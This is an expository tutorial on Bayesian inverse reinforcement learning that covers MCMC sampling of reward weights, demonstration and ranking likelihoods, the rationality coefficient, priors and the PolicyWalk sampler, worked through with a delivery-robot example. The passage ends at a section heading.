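# Sampling reward functions with Markov chain Monte Carlo for safe imitation learning

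## Why imitation learning leaves the reward uncertain

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of somebody doing it, without a hand-written objective. The examples usually fit many different objectives, and a system that settles on one of them can behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of random-walk algorithms for sampling from a probability distribution, produces thousands of plausible objectives where most other methods produce one. The designer can then check how a proposed behaviour would perform under each. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot trained by example to lift patients from their beds. Before using the robot, the hospital would want a bound on how far its behaviour might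 fall short of the best possible.

### States, policies and demonstrations

Most work on the subject describes a task as a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a delivery robot's position, its load and the condition of the floor. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

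A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. The *return* of a run, or trajectory, is the sum of its rewards. Many papers multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count less and infinite sums stay finite. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

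In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for a good policy. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to keep changing lanes, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could specify those weights with any confidence.

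Imitation learning starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded runs by a person or another system, and sometimes from *rankings*, which are judgments that one run was better than another. *Behavioural cloning*, the direct approach, fits a mapping from states to the actions that the demonstrator took. It takes little computation, but Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that its errors compound. A small mistake leads to a state slightly unlike the demonstrated ones, where the next mistake is more likely. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function behind the demonstrations and then computes a policy for that reward. The extra step helps when the environment changes, because the system can compute a new policy from the old reward, which it can't do with only a cloned policy.

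### A policy's value as a product of two vectors

Work on reward uncertainty usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. The features φ(s) are k numbers that describe state s, the reward weights w are k numbers that describe what matters, and

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Putting this into the definition of value gives

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·Φ.

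The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they factor out of both the sum and the expectation. This leaves Φ, the policy's expected feature counts (Abbeel and Ng write it μ). The return of a single run is likewise w times the features summed along that run.

A delivery robot's reward might have two features, the number of packages delivered and the number of stretches of wet floor crossed. The robot can take a direct route that delivers five packages and crosses four wet stretches, so Φ = (5, 4), or a detour that delivers four packages and crosses none, so Φ = (4, 0). The direct route has value 5w₁ + 4w₂ and the detour has value 4w₁, so the direct route is better exactly when w₁ + 4w₂ is positive. If w₁ = 1, the direct route is better when the penalty for crossing a wet stretch is less than a quarter of the reward for delivering a package, and the detour is better when the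 penalty is larger than that.

In the identity V = w·Φ, w represents the objective, and Φ depends only on the policy and the environment. The designer therefore has to compute Φ only once per policy, though this may take a planning computation or many simulated runs. Scoring the policy under another candidate reward then takes k multiplications, so the designer can practically score it under a hundred thousand rewards.

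Brown and Niekum note that making the reward linear in the weights does not limit which rewards can be expressed, because the features can be any function of the state. If every state has its own feature, for example, the weights can represent any reward. A neural network can also learn a compact set of features from raw images. Brown and colleagues trained such a network on Atari games, froze everything except its last layer, and used the 64 numbers feeding that layer as φ(s). Abbeel and Ng showed that when the features cannot represent the true reward exactly, their algorithm's extra loss is at most proportional to the best linear fit's largest error in any state. That error could be large if the features leave out wet floor.

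### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave some of the earliest algorithms for the problem. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, which they called degeneracy.

The most extreme reward in that set is zero everywhere. It makes all policies equally good, so any demonstration is optimal. In the linear-programming method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), constant rewards like this one satisfy the basic constraints, and a solver may return one unless the designer adds further conditions. A zero reward also passes any test that measures only how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible behaviour. If the learner instead assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks better actions, a zero reward predicts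 random behaviour, so consistent behaviour is evidence against it.

Rescaling is another source of uncertainty, because multiplying all the weights by ten changes no decision. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to counting money in dollars or in cents. They prove that adding a constant c to every state's reward also changes no decision, since over an endless discounted run it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that constant shifts are harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. A robot that earns an extra point per step and can decide when to finish has a reason to delay finishing.

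Multiplying all the reward weights by ten does not change which policy is best, but if the robot takes the wrong route, its regret (the shortfall from the best policy's return) becomes ten times larger. Brown and Niekum therefore normalise the weights, fixing their total size, before they bound regret. Infinitely many rewards remain possible after normalisation.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function ψ of the state, and add γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a run the additions cancel in pairs:

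Σₜ γᵗ[γψ(sₜ₊₁) − ψ(sₜ)] = −ψ(s₀).

Only the term for the starting state is left, and no policy can change where it starts, so the ordering of policies stays the same. For the robot, one version of the reward gives a full point on delivery, and another gives half a point for picking up a package and half a point for handing it over. Leaving discounting aside, every run that ends with the robot empty gets the same total under both. Ng and colleagues (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* that shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward can change the optimal policy.

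Finally, the reward is uncertain in states that no demonstration visited. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out layers of bricks with a ball, the best demonstration that Brown and colleagues used scored 32 points. They suggest that the demonstrations were too weak to rule out a reward for hitting only the lower bricks. One cannot tell from such data whether the upper bricks are worthless or the player never reached them. This ambiguity is the most likely to cause harm, because a policy better than the demonstrator's will often visit states that the demonstrator did not.

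### What more data can settle

Some of this uncertainty comes from having few examples, and some would remain even with unlimited examples. If two rewards lead the demonstrator to behave identically, they generate identical data, so no estimator can tell them apart. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as a property of the model rather than of any estimator.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of each kind. If the demonstrator chooses better actions with higher probability but occasionally tries every action, enough demonstrations will cover every reachable state. For rewards that depend only on states and actions, the remaining ambiguity is then potential shaping plus the reward of unreachable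 states. A perfectly optimal demonstrator is less informative because it may never enter a reachable room, and an observer then learns only that going there would not have increased the demonstrator's total reward.

Noise also helps when the data are rankings. A judge who never errs reveals only which of two runs is better. If the judge errs more often when two runs are close, the margin between them can be inferred from the error rate, and this determines the scale of the reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of each comparison. It also requires knowing how noisy the judge is, because doubling the weights and halving the judge's sensitivity to differences leaves the predicted rankings unchanged. In practice, it would be unwise to rely on data to determine the scale.

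Demonstrations in new environments can resolve more of the uncertainty about the reward than further demonstrations in the same one. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity in how a reward is written, such as its units, from ambiguity that persists because the demonstrator never faced a revealing choice. They prove that an experimenter who can change the environment freely can eliminate the second kind with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, and for such rewards a change of environment can even distinguish candidates that shaping had made indistinguishable. People training a hospital robot can rarely rearrange the hospital freely, and Amin and Singh also study the case in which the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments.

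How much of this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. A designer who wants an optimal policy for the same environment can ignore shaping and scale, but transferring the reward to a different environment can cause problems. Suppose a robot turning a corner slips one time in ten. A reward of 1 for staying upright and 0 for slipping averages 0.9 per turn, and so does a reward of 0 for staying upright and 9 for slipping, so demonstrations on that floor cannot distinguish the two. On a slicker floor, turning earns less on average under the first reward and more under the second, so they favor opposite behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a learned reward can depend on the state an action leads to, it is essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics change. A reward on the current state alone, like the robot's R(s), avoids this particular problem.

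The kind of data can matter more than the amount. The robot's supervisor compared two runs and preferred the one with Φ = (3, 1) to the one with Φ = (1, 1). Their returns are 3w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₂, which differ by 2w₁. The ranking is good evidence that deliveries are worth something, but the wet-floor weight w₂ cancels because both runs crossed one wet stretch. It would also cancel in a thousand more rankings between runs with equal wet-floor counts. A single ranking between runs with Φ = (2, 4) and Φ = (1, 0) would be directly relevant to the choice of route, because their returns differ by w₁ + 4w₂.

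### Many draws in place of one estimate

Early IRL methods responded to ambiguity by choosing one of the many possible rewards. Ng and Russell proposed picking the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Abbeel and Ng avoided having to identify the reward by matching the demonstrator's feature counts. If a policy's feature counts lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then w·Φ for the two differs by at most ε for every w of size 1 or less, so the policy does about as well as the demonstrator whatever the true reward is. But matching also ties the system to the demonstrator's level, so a robot that matches a careless demonstrator's counts will cross just as much wet floor.

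Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer. In their example an expert keeps returning to a state s₁, from which chance leads back to s₁ or on to s₂ or s₃. Perhaps the expert values s₁ itself, or perhaps s₁ is merely the way to s₂, or to s₃. They kept all three explanations and gave each a probability, using Bayes' rule:

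P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

The prior P(w) expresses what the designer thought about the weights w before seeing the data D, and the likelihood P(D | w) is the probability of the observed choices if w were the true weights. Their product, divided by a constant, is the posterior P(w | D), the probability of each weight vector given the data. The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so a sampler draws weight vectors from it. Multiplying each one by a policy's Φ gives that policy's value under each plausible reward.

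Five weight vectors, picked by hand, illustrate such a list for the robot. Each gives the preferred run an advantage of exactly 2, so they all fit the supervisor's ranking equally well.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Direct route, 5w₁ + 4w₂ | Detour, 4w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 7 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| (1, −0.25) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 4 |
| (1, −2) | −3 | 4 |

The detour is worth 4 whatever the value of w₂, the weight on wet floor, while the direct route ranges from 7 down to −3. A single estimate of w₂ hides this range. If the prior is symmetric about zero and treats the two weights as independent, both the average and the most probable value of w₂ are zero, and the robot takes the direct route as though wet floor were harmless. With the full list, a designer can examine the low end of the range, which VaR (value at risk) and CVaR (conditional value at risk) summarise.

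A weakness of the list is that its spread in w₂ comes entirely from the prior, because the ranking carries no information about that weight. A designer who starts out confident that wet floor hardly matters will get a reassuringly narrow range of w₂ values from the same evidence.

### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the environment

The spread across draws is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward. The environment also adds chance, as when the robot's wheels slip or a door on the detour is shut, and this is often called aleatoric uncertainty. More rankings can reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not how often the wheels slip. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, stress the difference because several earlier risk-averse imitation methods dealt with chance in the environment and tried to match the caution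 of an already careful demonstrator.

The identity V = w·Φ separates uncertainty about the reward from chance events such as slips and shut doors. Φ is an expectation, so it already averages over those events, and the list of values doesn't show how much outcomes vary between runs. A detour that delivers four packages every time has Φ = (4, 0), and so does one that delivers eight on half its runs and none on the rest, so both get the same value under every draw. Anyone concerned about the runs that deliver nothing has to measure that risk separately.

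## Choosing the features, the likelihood and the prior

The designer must define the posterior before sampling from it. This means choosing the features φ, which determine what rewards are possible; a likelihood P(D | w), which links rewards to behaviour; and a prior P(w). The likelihood includes a rationality coefficient β, which sets how much to trust the person who supplied the data.

### Features

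Hand-written features suit tasks where the designer can list what might matter. In a simulated highway task, Brown and Niekum let the reward depend on six binary features, five for the car's lane and one for a collision. With so few weights, a single demonstration can rule out many reward functions, and anyone can check whether a sampled reward function penalises collisions by looking at its weights.

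At the other extreme, Ramachandran and Amir gave every state its own reward, which amounts to one feature per state and leaves the learner little basis for generalising. If a person steers around the wet patch outside the lift, the learner gets no evidence about the wet patch outside the pharmacy, because the two have separate weights, unless the prior links them. With a shared wet-floor feature, the learner can apply what it learns from one patch to the other, but it also treats all wet floor alike.

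In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) chose features for a robot that learns where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. They centred a smooth bump on each object, exp(−‖x − c‖²/σ²), where x is the item's position and c is the object's. A positive weight rewards placing the item near that object, and a negative weight penalises it. They also spaced nine bumps evenly over the table, in case the demonstrator cared about a fixed spot, such as the centre, and not about the other objects.

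Nobody can list the features of raw images by hand, so the designer trains a network to produce them, as with the 64 numbers used for Atari games. Because these features have no names, it is hard to interpret the weight on any one of them, and harder still to choose a sensible prior for it.

Sampling cannot recover a feature that the designer left out, because the sampler changes only w, not φ. If the delivery robot's features omit wet floor, every draw gives the direct route a value of 5w₁ and the detour a value of 4w₁. The direct route is then better under every draw with positive w₁, so the designer sees no spread in the preferred route across those draws. If the demonstrator takes the detour to stay dry, the model can treat this only as a mistake or as evidence of a negative w₁, meaning a dislike of delivering packages. Adding extra features reduces this risk somewhat, but each one adds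 a weight that the prior alone determines until the data provide information about it.

Features of the current state cannot express some preferences. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses a gridworld in which an agent that has got wet should dry off with a towel before it recharges, so the reward at the charger depends on what happened earlier. The paper's method infers a small automaton that tracks such events, and the designer fixes its number of internal states in advance. A designer who already knows which events matter can instead add a feature such as "wheels are wet" to the state.

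### A likelihood for demonstrated actions

The likelihood for demonstrations uses Q-values. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where V*(s′) is the value of the best policy starting from s′. Ramachandran and Amir made an action's probability grow exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)).

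The sum runs over all actions b available in s, and the formula is called a softmax. Multiplying the probabilities of all demonstrated state–action pairs gives P(D | w). *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the sampler with an approximation but still relies on the formula's optimal Q-values and rationality coefficient.

If we treat the choice between the robot's two routes as a single decision and ignore discounting, the Q-values are 5w₁ + 4w₂ for the direct route and 4w₁ for the detour. With β = 1, a demonstrator takes the detour with probability 0.95 under w = (1, −1), 0.5 under (1, −0.25) and 0.05 under (1, 0.5). Observing one detour therefore shifts the posterior strongly towards a penalty on wet floor, which the supervisor's ranking of two equally wet runs could not do.

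A demonstration is this informative because the formula compares the chosen action with everything else the person could have done. That comparison also takes a lot of computation, because Q* depends on the best behaviour after the current action, which in turn depends on w. A heavier penalty on wet floor may change the best turn at the next junction, which changes the value of each action at this one. So the sampler has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, using a model of the environment or a simulator. Brown and colleagues point out that in visual control tasks, reinforcement learning can take hours or days to solve one such problem.

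Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise return, is not experimenting, and follows a fixed policy. The last assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the state–action pairs as if they were independent observations, which can exaggerate the evidence. If the demonstrator waits fifty steps at the same door, the product counts this as fifty independent pieces of evidence for waiting. Brown and Niekum found the likelihood sensitive to such imbalances and deleted duplicate pairs. On the other hand, the formula can be used with fragmentary data, since the pairs can come from unconnected moments.

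Using Q* here is odd because it assumes the person will act perfectly from the next step on, while the same formula models them as continuing to make mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead use "soft" Q-values, which allow for randomness in later choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that the two versions leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

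### A likelihood for ranked runs

For rankings, Brown and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature counts of two runs, the probability that the judge prefers run j is

P(j over i | w) = exp(β w·Φⱼ) / [exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φⱼ − Φᵢ))).

The formula uses only the feature counts of the recorded runs, so the sampler needs neither a planner nor a model of the environment. The runs can be poor, the judge does not have to be able to do the task, and not every pair has to be compared. But the designer assumes that the judge weighs the whole run and errs at a rate that depends only on the difference in return between the two runs. This assumption fails if the judge mostly remembers how a run ended.

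Brown and colleagues compared the two likelihoods on 100 random 6×6 gridworlds with four binary features, where planning takes little compute. They set β = 50 for both and measured the average regret of the policy that was optimal for the mean reward. The rankings came from the true reward and contained no errors.

| Data and likelihood | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
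| Optimal runs, action likelihood | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random runs, ranking likelihood | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The same kind of random runs, action likelihood | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Optimal runs ranked above random ones, ranking likelihood | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Two good demonstrations do far better than two ranked runs, which yield only one comparison. By ten runs the gap has closed, even though the ranked runs were random wandering. In the third row, the data don't match the likelihood. With β = 50, the action likelihood treats random moves as nearly perfect, and more runs don't help. A smaller β would do less harm, but the correct value for random moves is zero, which makes them uninformative. Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that accepts good and bad examples, but its best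 regret with 20 ranked runs was 0.843, against 0.006 for the ranking likelihood.

In simulations where the person was equally rational in both formats, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when rationality (β) was high, and less informative when it was low. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of possible runs, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas the designer of a comparison can choose two runs that differ in an informative way.

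### How far to trust the person

The two runs the supervisor ranked differ in return by 2w₁. The table shows how strongly that one preference favours w₁ = 1 over w₁ = −1 as β changes.

| β | Probability of the ranking if w₁ = 1 | If w₁ = −1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

At β = 0.1, the ranking barely affects the draws. At β = 5, if the supervisor clicked the wrong button, almost no draws will have the correct sign.

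The effect of β depends on the size of the returns it multiplies. Brown and colleagues used 50 in their small gridworlds and 1 for Atari, where returns add up over hundreds or thousands of frames, so the lower value does not necessarily mean they trusted the Atari data less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that leaving β out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1. It adds that nobody can estimate β without a known reward to calibrate against, because larger weights with a proportionally smaller β predict the same choices.

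Brown and Niekum tested how a wrong value of β (their c) affects a safety bound. In 200 random 9×9 gridworlds, their demonstrator took an optimal action 80 percent of the time and a random one 20 percent of the time. They used the draws to compute an upper limit on the regret of a learned policy, then compared it with the true regret. With β between 1 and 10, the limit was nearly always above the true regret and still tighter than a worst-case calculation. With β = 50 it was tighter still, but it often fell below the true regret because the model fitted the random actions as if they were deliberate, so tightness alone is a poor basis for choosing β. Earlier work had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators.

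Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops: overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. This is partly because a single mistake by the person can nearly rule out the true reward when β is large. If the person makes a choice whose true return is g below the best available, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). For g = 1, raising β from 1 to 10 lowers this bound from 0.37 to 0.00005.

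Even when the person is perfect, the true reward does not always maximise the likelihood. Their argument that a low β is harmless in that case assumes that it does, at any β, and so is too strong. The likelihood rises with the margin between the two runs, so among weights of equal total size, (1, 0) fits the supervisor's ranking best, even if the true weights are (0.5, −0.5). Their advice to err on the low side still looks right for safety work, where hiding danger with too narrow a posterior is worse than losing some performance with one that is too wide.

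Measuring β is better where possible. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the β that made the responses most probable. In a study with seven participants, the researchers made demonstrations hard by giving the controls slippery dynamics. Fitting β improved on the default of 1 for demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The sample was small, and people can't always be asked to act on a reward that is not their own.

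A single β also treats all of a person's judgments as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) sets a separate β for each comparison between a language model's outputs. Another language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the judgment, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. A comparison with β near 0 has almost no effect on the learned reward.

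β also affects the search. Topper and colleagues report that if β is too low, rewards that fit the data worse can look more plausible than the true one. If β is too high, even similar rewards have very different likelihoods, so the search gets stuck and the prior hardly matters.

### The size of the weights

One reason to fix the size of the weights is that regret grows in proportion to it. Another is that if w ranks every pair in the data correctly, scaling w up makes those rankings more probable, with the probability approaching 1. Under a flat prior over all weight vectors, the posterior then has infinite total mass, and a sampler would keep drifting towards larger weights. Ramachandran and Amir suggest such a prior for designers who would rather not specify a maximum reward, but it fails in this case.

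Brown and Niekum use the L1 convention, in which the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. If the features lie between 0 and 1, every state's reward then lies between −1 and 1. Brown and colleagues use the L2 convention for Atari, in which the squares of the weights sum to 1. The direction (1, −1) becomes (0.5, −0.5) under L1 and (0.71, −0.71) under L2, while (1, 0) stays the same under both. Taking the direct route when the truth is (1, −1) therefore loses 1.5 units of reward under L1 and 2.1 under L2, while taking the detour when the truth is (1, 0) loses 1 under either. With 64 equal weights, each weight is eight times as large under L2 as under L1.

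The uniform prior also depends on the choice of norm. With two features, spreading probability evenly along the L1 diamond gives directions near an axis, where one feature dominates, twice the density of directions near the diagonal. Spreading it evenly around the L2 circle gives every direction the same density. The difference has little effect in the robot example. Among weights with positive w₁, the direct route is better in 60 percent under L1 and 58 percent under L2.

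Returns therefore have no natural unit, and a regret of 1.5 is neither large nor small in itself. The numbers would also change if the designer measured wet floor in metres. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggest dividing regret by the best policy's value to obtain a percentage. Under w = (1, −1), the best value is 4 and the direct route earns 1, a loss of 75 percent. Adding a bonus of 4 to every run would change no decision, but it would reduce the loss to 37.5 percent. The percentage is therefore useful only when zero return has a clear meaning.

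The bonus makes no difference to the Bradley–Terry model either. Adding b to every return multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula by exp(βb), which cancels. Potential shaping cancels in the same way if all the runs start in the same state. Rescaling does not cancel, because multiplying w by 5 has the same effect as multiplying β by 5, and the table above shows how large that effect is. The ranking likelihood is therefore not invariant to all affine transformations, although Brown and colleagues describe it that way in an appendix.

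If runs i and j last Tᵢ and Tⱼ steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c(Tⱼ − Tᵢ) to run j's advantage. This changes the preference probability unless the runs are equally long. For example, if two runs of 140 and 100 steps have equal returns, an extra 0.05 per step gives the longer run an advantage of 2, and at β = 1 its chance of being preferred rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the better runs in the data also tend to be longer, the posterior will favour reward functions that reward the robot merely for continuing. This can happen whenever some combination of the features is constant, as in gridworlds where exactly one feature is active in each cell. Comparing clips of equal length avoids the problem. The action likelihood does not have this problem in endless tasks, where the constant raises every Q-value equally and cancels.

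### Priors

Ramachandran and Amir choose the prior to suit the task. They suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no opinion about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both concentrated around zero, when most states probably have negligible reward. For tasks with a few goal states, they propose a Beta distribution that peaks at low and high rewards. In adventure games, neighbouring states often have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. For these games they use an Ising prior, taken from the physics of magnets, which links each state to its neighbours.

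Methods that return a single reward also use a prior, whether or not their users state one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) recasts most of the earlier IRL algorithms as MAP estimation.

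Priors can also be hard constraints, which need particular care. For Atari, Brown and colleagues rejected every weight vector that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return, to make the rewards easier for reinforcement learning to optimise. They say this merely shifts the range of returns. But a linear reward with weights of fixed size generally has no free constant that could shift the returns, so the rule removes some directions altogether. In the robot's case, the lower-ranked run has Φ = (1, 1), so the rule requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. Of the five hand-picked weight vectors in the previous section, it removes only (1, −2), which gives the direct route a negative value.

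## Sampling reward weights with a Markov chain

Once the designer has chosen the features, the likelihood and the prior, it is easy to compute P(D | w)P(w) for any one weight vector w. To turn these products into probabilities, the designer must divide them by P(D), their integral over every possible w. This integral is easy to compute with two weights, but with the 64 weights of the Atari reward, trying just four values for each would take 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, evaluations. A Markov chain, which is a sequence of random moves that each depend only on the current position, can draw from the posterior without computing the integral.

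### Propose, compare, accept or keep

Metropolis–Hastings, one of the simplest MCMC algorithms, starts from some weight vector w and repeats three steps.

1. Propose: make a random change to w to get a candidate w′.
2. Compare: compute r = P(D | w′)P(w′) / [P(D | w)P(w)].
3. Accept or keep: if r is at least 1, move to w′. If r is below 1, move with probability r, and otherwise stay at w and record it again.

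The unknown constant P(D) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. A program that recorded only the accepted moves, leaving out the repeated entries from rejected ones, would produce the wrong distribution.

To see why the list ends up matching the posterior, suppose w is twice as probable as w′. The sampler accepts every proposed move from w′ to w, but only half of those from w to w′. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent only when the chain spends twice as long at w as at w′.

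This argument assumes a symmetric proposal, where the sampler proposes w′ from w as often as w from w′. Otherwise, r needs an extra factor, q(w | w′)/q(w′ | w), where q is the proposal probability. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), for example, draws each candidate reward and rationality coefficient afresh from the prior. The extra factor then cancels the prior terms and leaves the ratio of the likelihoods. But informative data make most such candidates implausible. If the posterior occupies a thousandth of the prior's range, roughly one proposal in a thousand lands in it.

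Small local steps avoid this. With the L2 convention, the weights lie on a sphere of radius 1. The sampler can add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight and divide the result by its length, which projects it back to the sphere. Every point on the ray through w′ ends up at w′, so the probability density of proposing w′ from w is proportional to

∫₀^∞ tᵏ⁻¹ exp(−‖t w′ − w‖² / 2σ²) dt,

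where k is the number of weights. Both vectors have length 1, so ‖t w′ − w‖² = t² − 2t w·w′ + 1. Swapping w and w′ changes nothing, and the proposal is symmetric.

The same trick fails under the L1 convention, because vectors whose absolute values sum to 1 can have different Euclidean lengths. For example, the squared length is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, −0.5). Brown and Niekum therefore used a different move. For each pair of features, their sampler shifts a fixed 0.01 from the absolute value of one weight to that of the other, in a random direction. When a weight reaches zero, it changes sign and its absolute value starts growing again.

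Suppose β = 1, the prior is uniform on the circle, and the chain is currently at w = (0.8, 0.6). The preferred run in the supervisor's ranking has an advantage of 2w₁ = 1.6, so the likelihood of that ranking is 1/(1 + exp(−1.6)) = 0.832.

| Candidate w′ | Likelihood | Ratio r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.769 | 0.92 | accept with probability 0.92 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.832 | 1 | always accept |
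| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.168 | 0.20 | accept with probability 0.20 |

The sampler always accepts (0.8, −0.6) because the ranking contains no information about wet floor. It accepts a candidate that penalises deliveries one time in five, which is reasonable after a single comparison. This example is small enough to integrate directly, so we can calculate what a long enough run should produce. About 76 percent of the draws should have positive w₁, half should have negative w₂, and 56 percent should favour the direct route.

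### PolicyWalk

The comparison step takes almost no computation for rankings, but a likelihood for demonstrated actions requires the optimal Q-values under every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir designed their 2007 sampler, PolicyWalk, to reduce that computation. For N states, a reward function R is a list of N numbers, one per state, and the sampler walks on a grid of such lists with spacing δ.

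1. Start at a random grid point and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, a planning algorithm that alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to better actions.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random as the candidate.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the candidate rewards.
4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, restart policy iteration from π to find the new optimal policy. Otherwise keep π.
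5. Accept or reject the candidate with the usual ratio, and go back to step 2.

For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so step 3 can compute them without searching for a better policy. If no action has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, π is still optimal and its Q-values can be used in the likelihood. In the robot example with w₁ = 1, the direct route is optimal until w₂ falls below −0.25. On a grid with spacing 0.05, a move from −0.10 to −0.15 doesn't change the policy, and only the move from −0.25 to −0.30 requires replanning. Even then, the new policy usually differs little from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

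PolicyWalk reduces the computation needed for planning but doesn't eliminate it, and it requires a model of the environment. Brown and Niekum had no such model for their driving simulator, so they computed the Q-values with Q-learning, which learns them by trial and error.

Ramachandran and Amir checked the sampler on a 16-state problem, where they could generate rewards at random and keep those that led the expert to the same trajectory. The sampled rewards looked very close to this reference set in scatter plots. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that PolicyWalk *mixes* rapidly, meaning that the number of steps it needs to approach the posterior grows only polynomially with the problem size N. For a uniform prior on rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, with Rmax shrinking in proportion to 1/N, it gets within error ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps.

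The proof uses the fact that a random walk explores quickly when the logarithm of the posterior is nearly concave, like a single hill with no deep valleys. Ramachandran and Amir show that the log posterior differs from a concave function by at most 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ), and their bound on the number of steps grows with the exponential of twice this gap. Making Rmax proportional to 1/N keeps the exponential factor constant, but it can still be huge. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, the gap is 20 and the factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem therefore shows how the number of steps scales but doesn't give a usable estimate of how many are needed.

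A small Rmax does restrict the posterior, although they add that it is not really a restriction because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. Rescaling preserves the optimal policy but not the posterior. If β stays fixed while the rewards shrink, the Q-values move closer together, and the whole data set can favour one reward over another by no more than a fixed factor, however large the problem. To restore the contrast, β must grow in proportion to N, and the bound then grows exponentially. The theorem is therefore of little use for a reliable demonstrator, who is modelled with a high β, and the designer has to check convergence on the chain itself.

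### Why the mean reward is a good single choice

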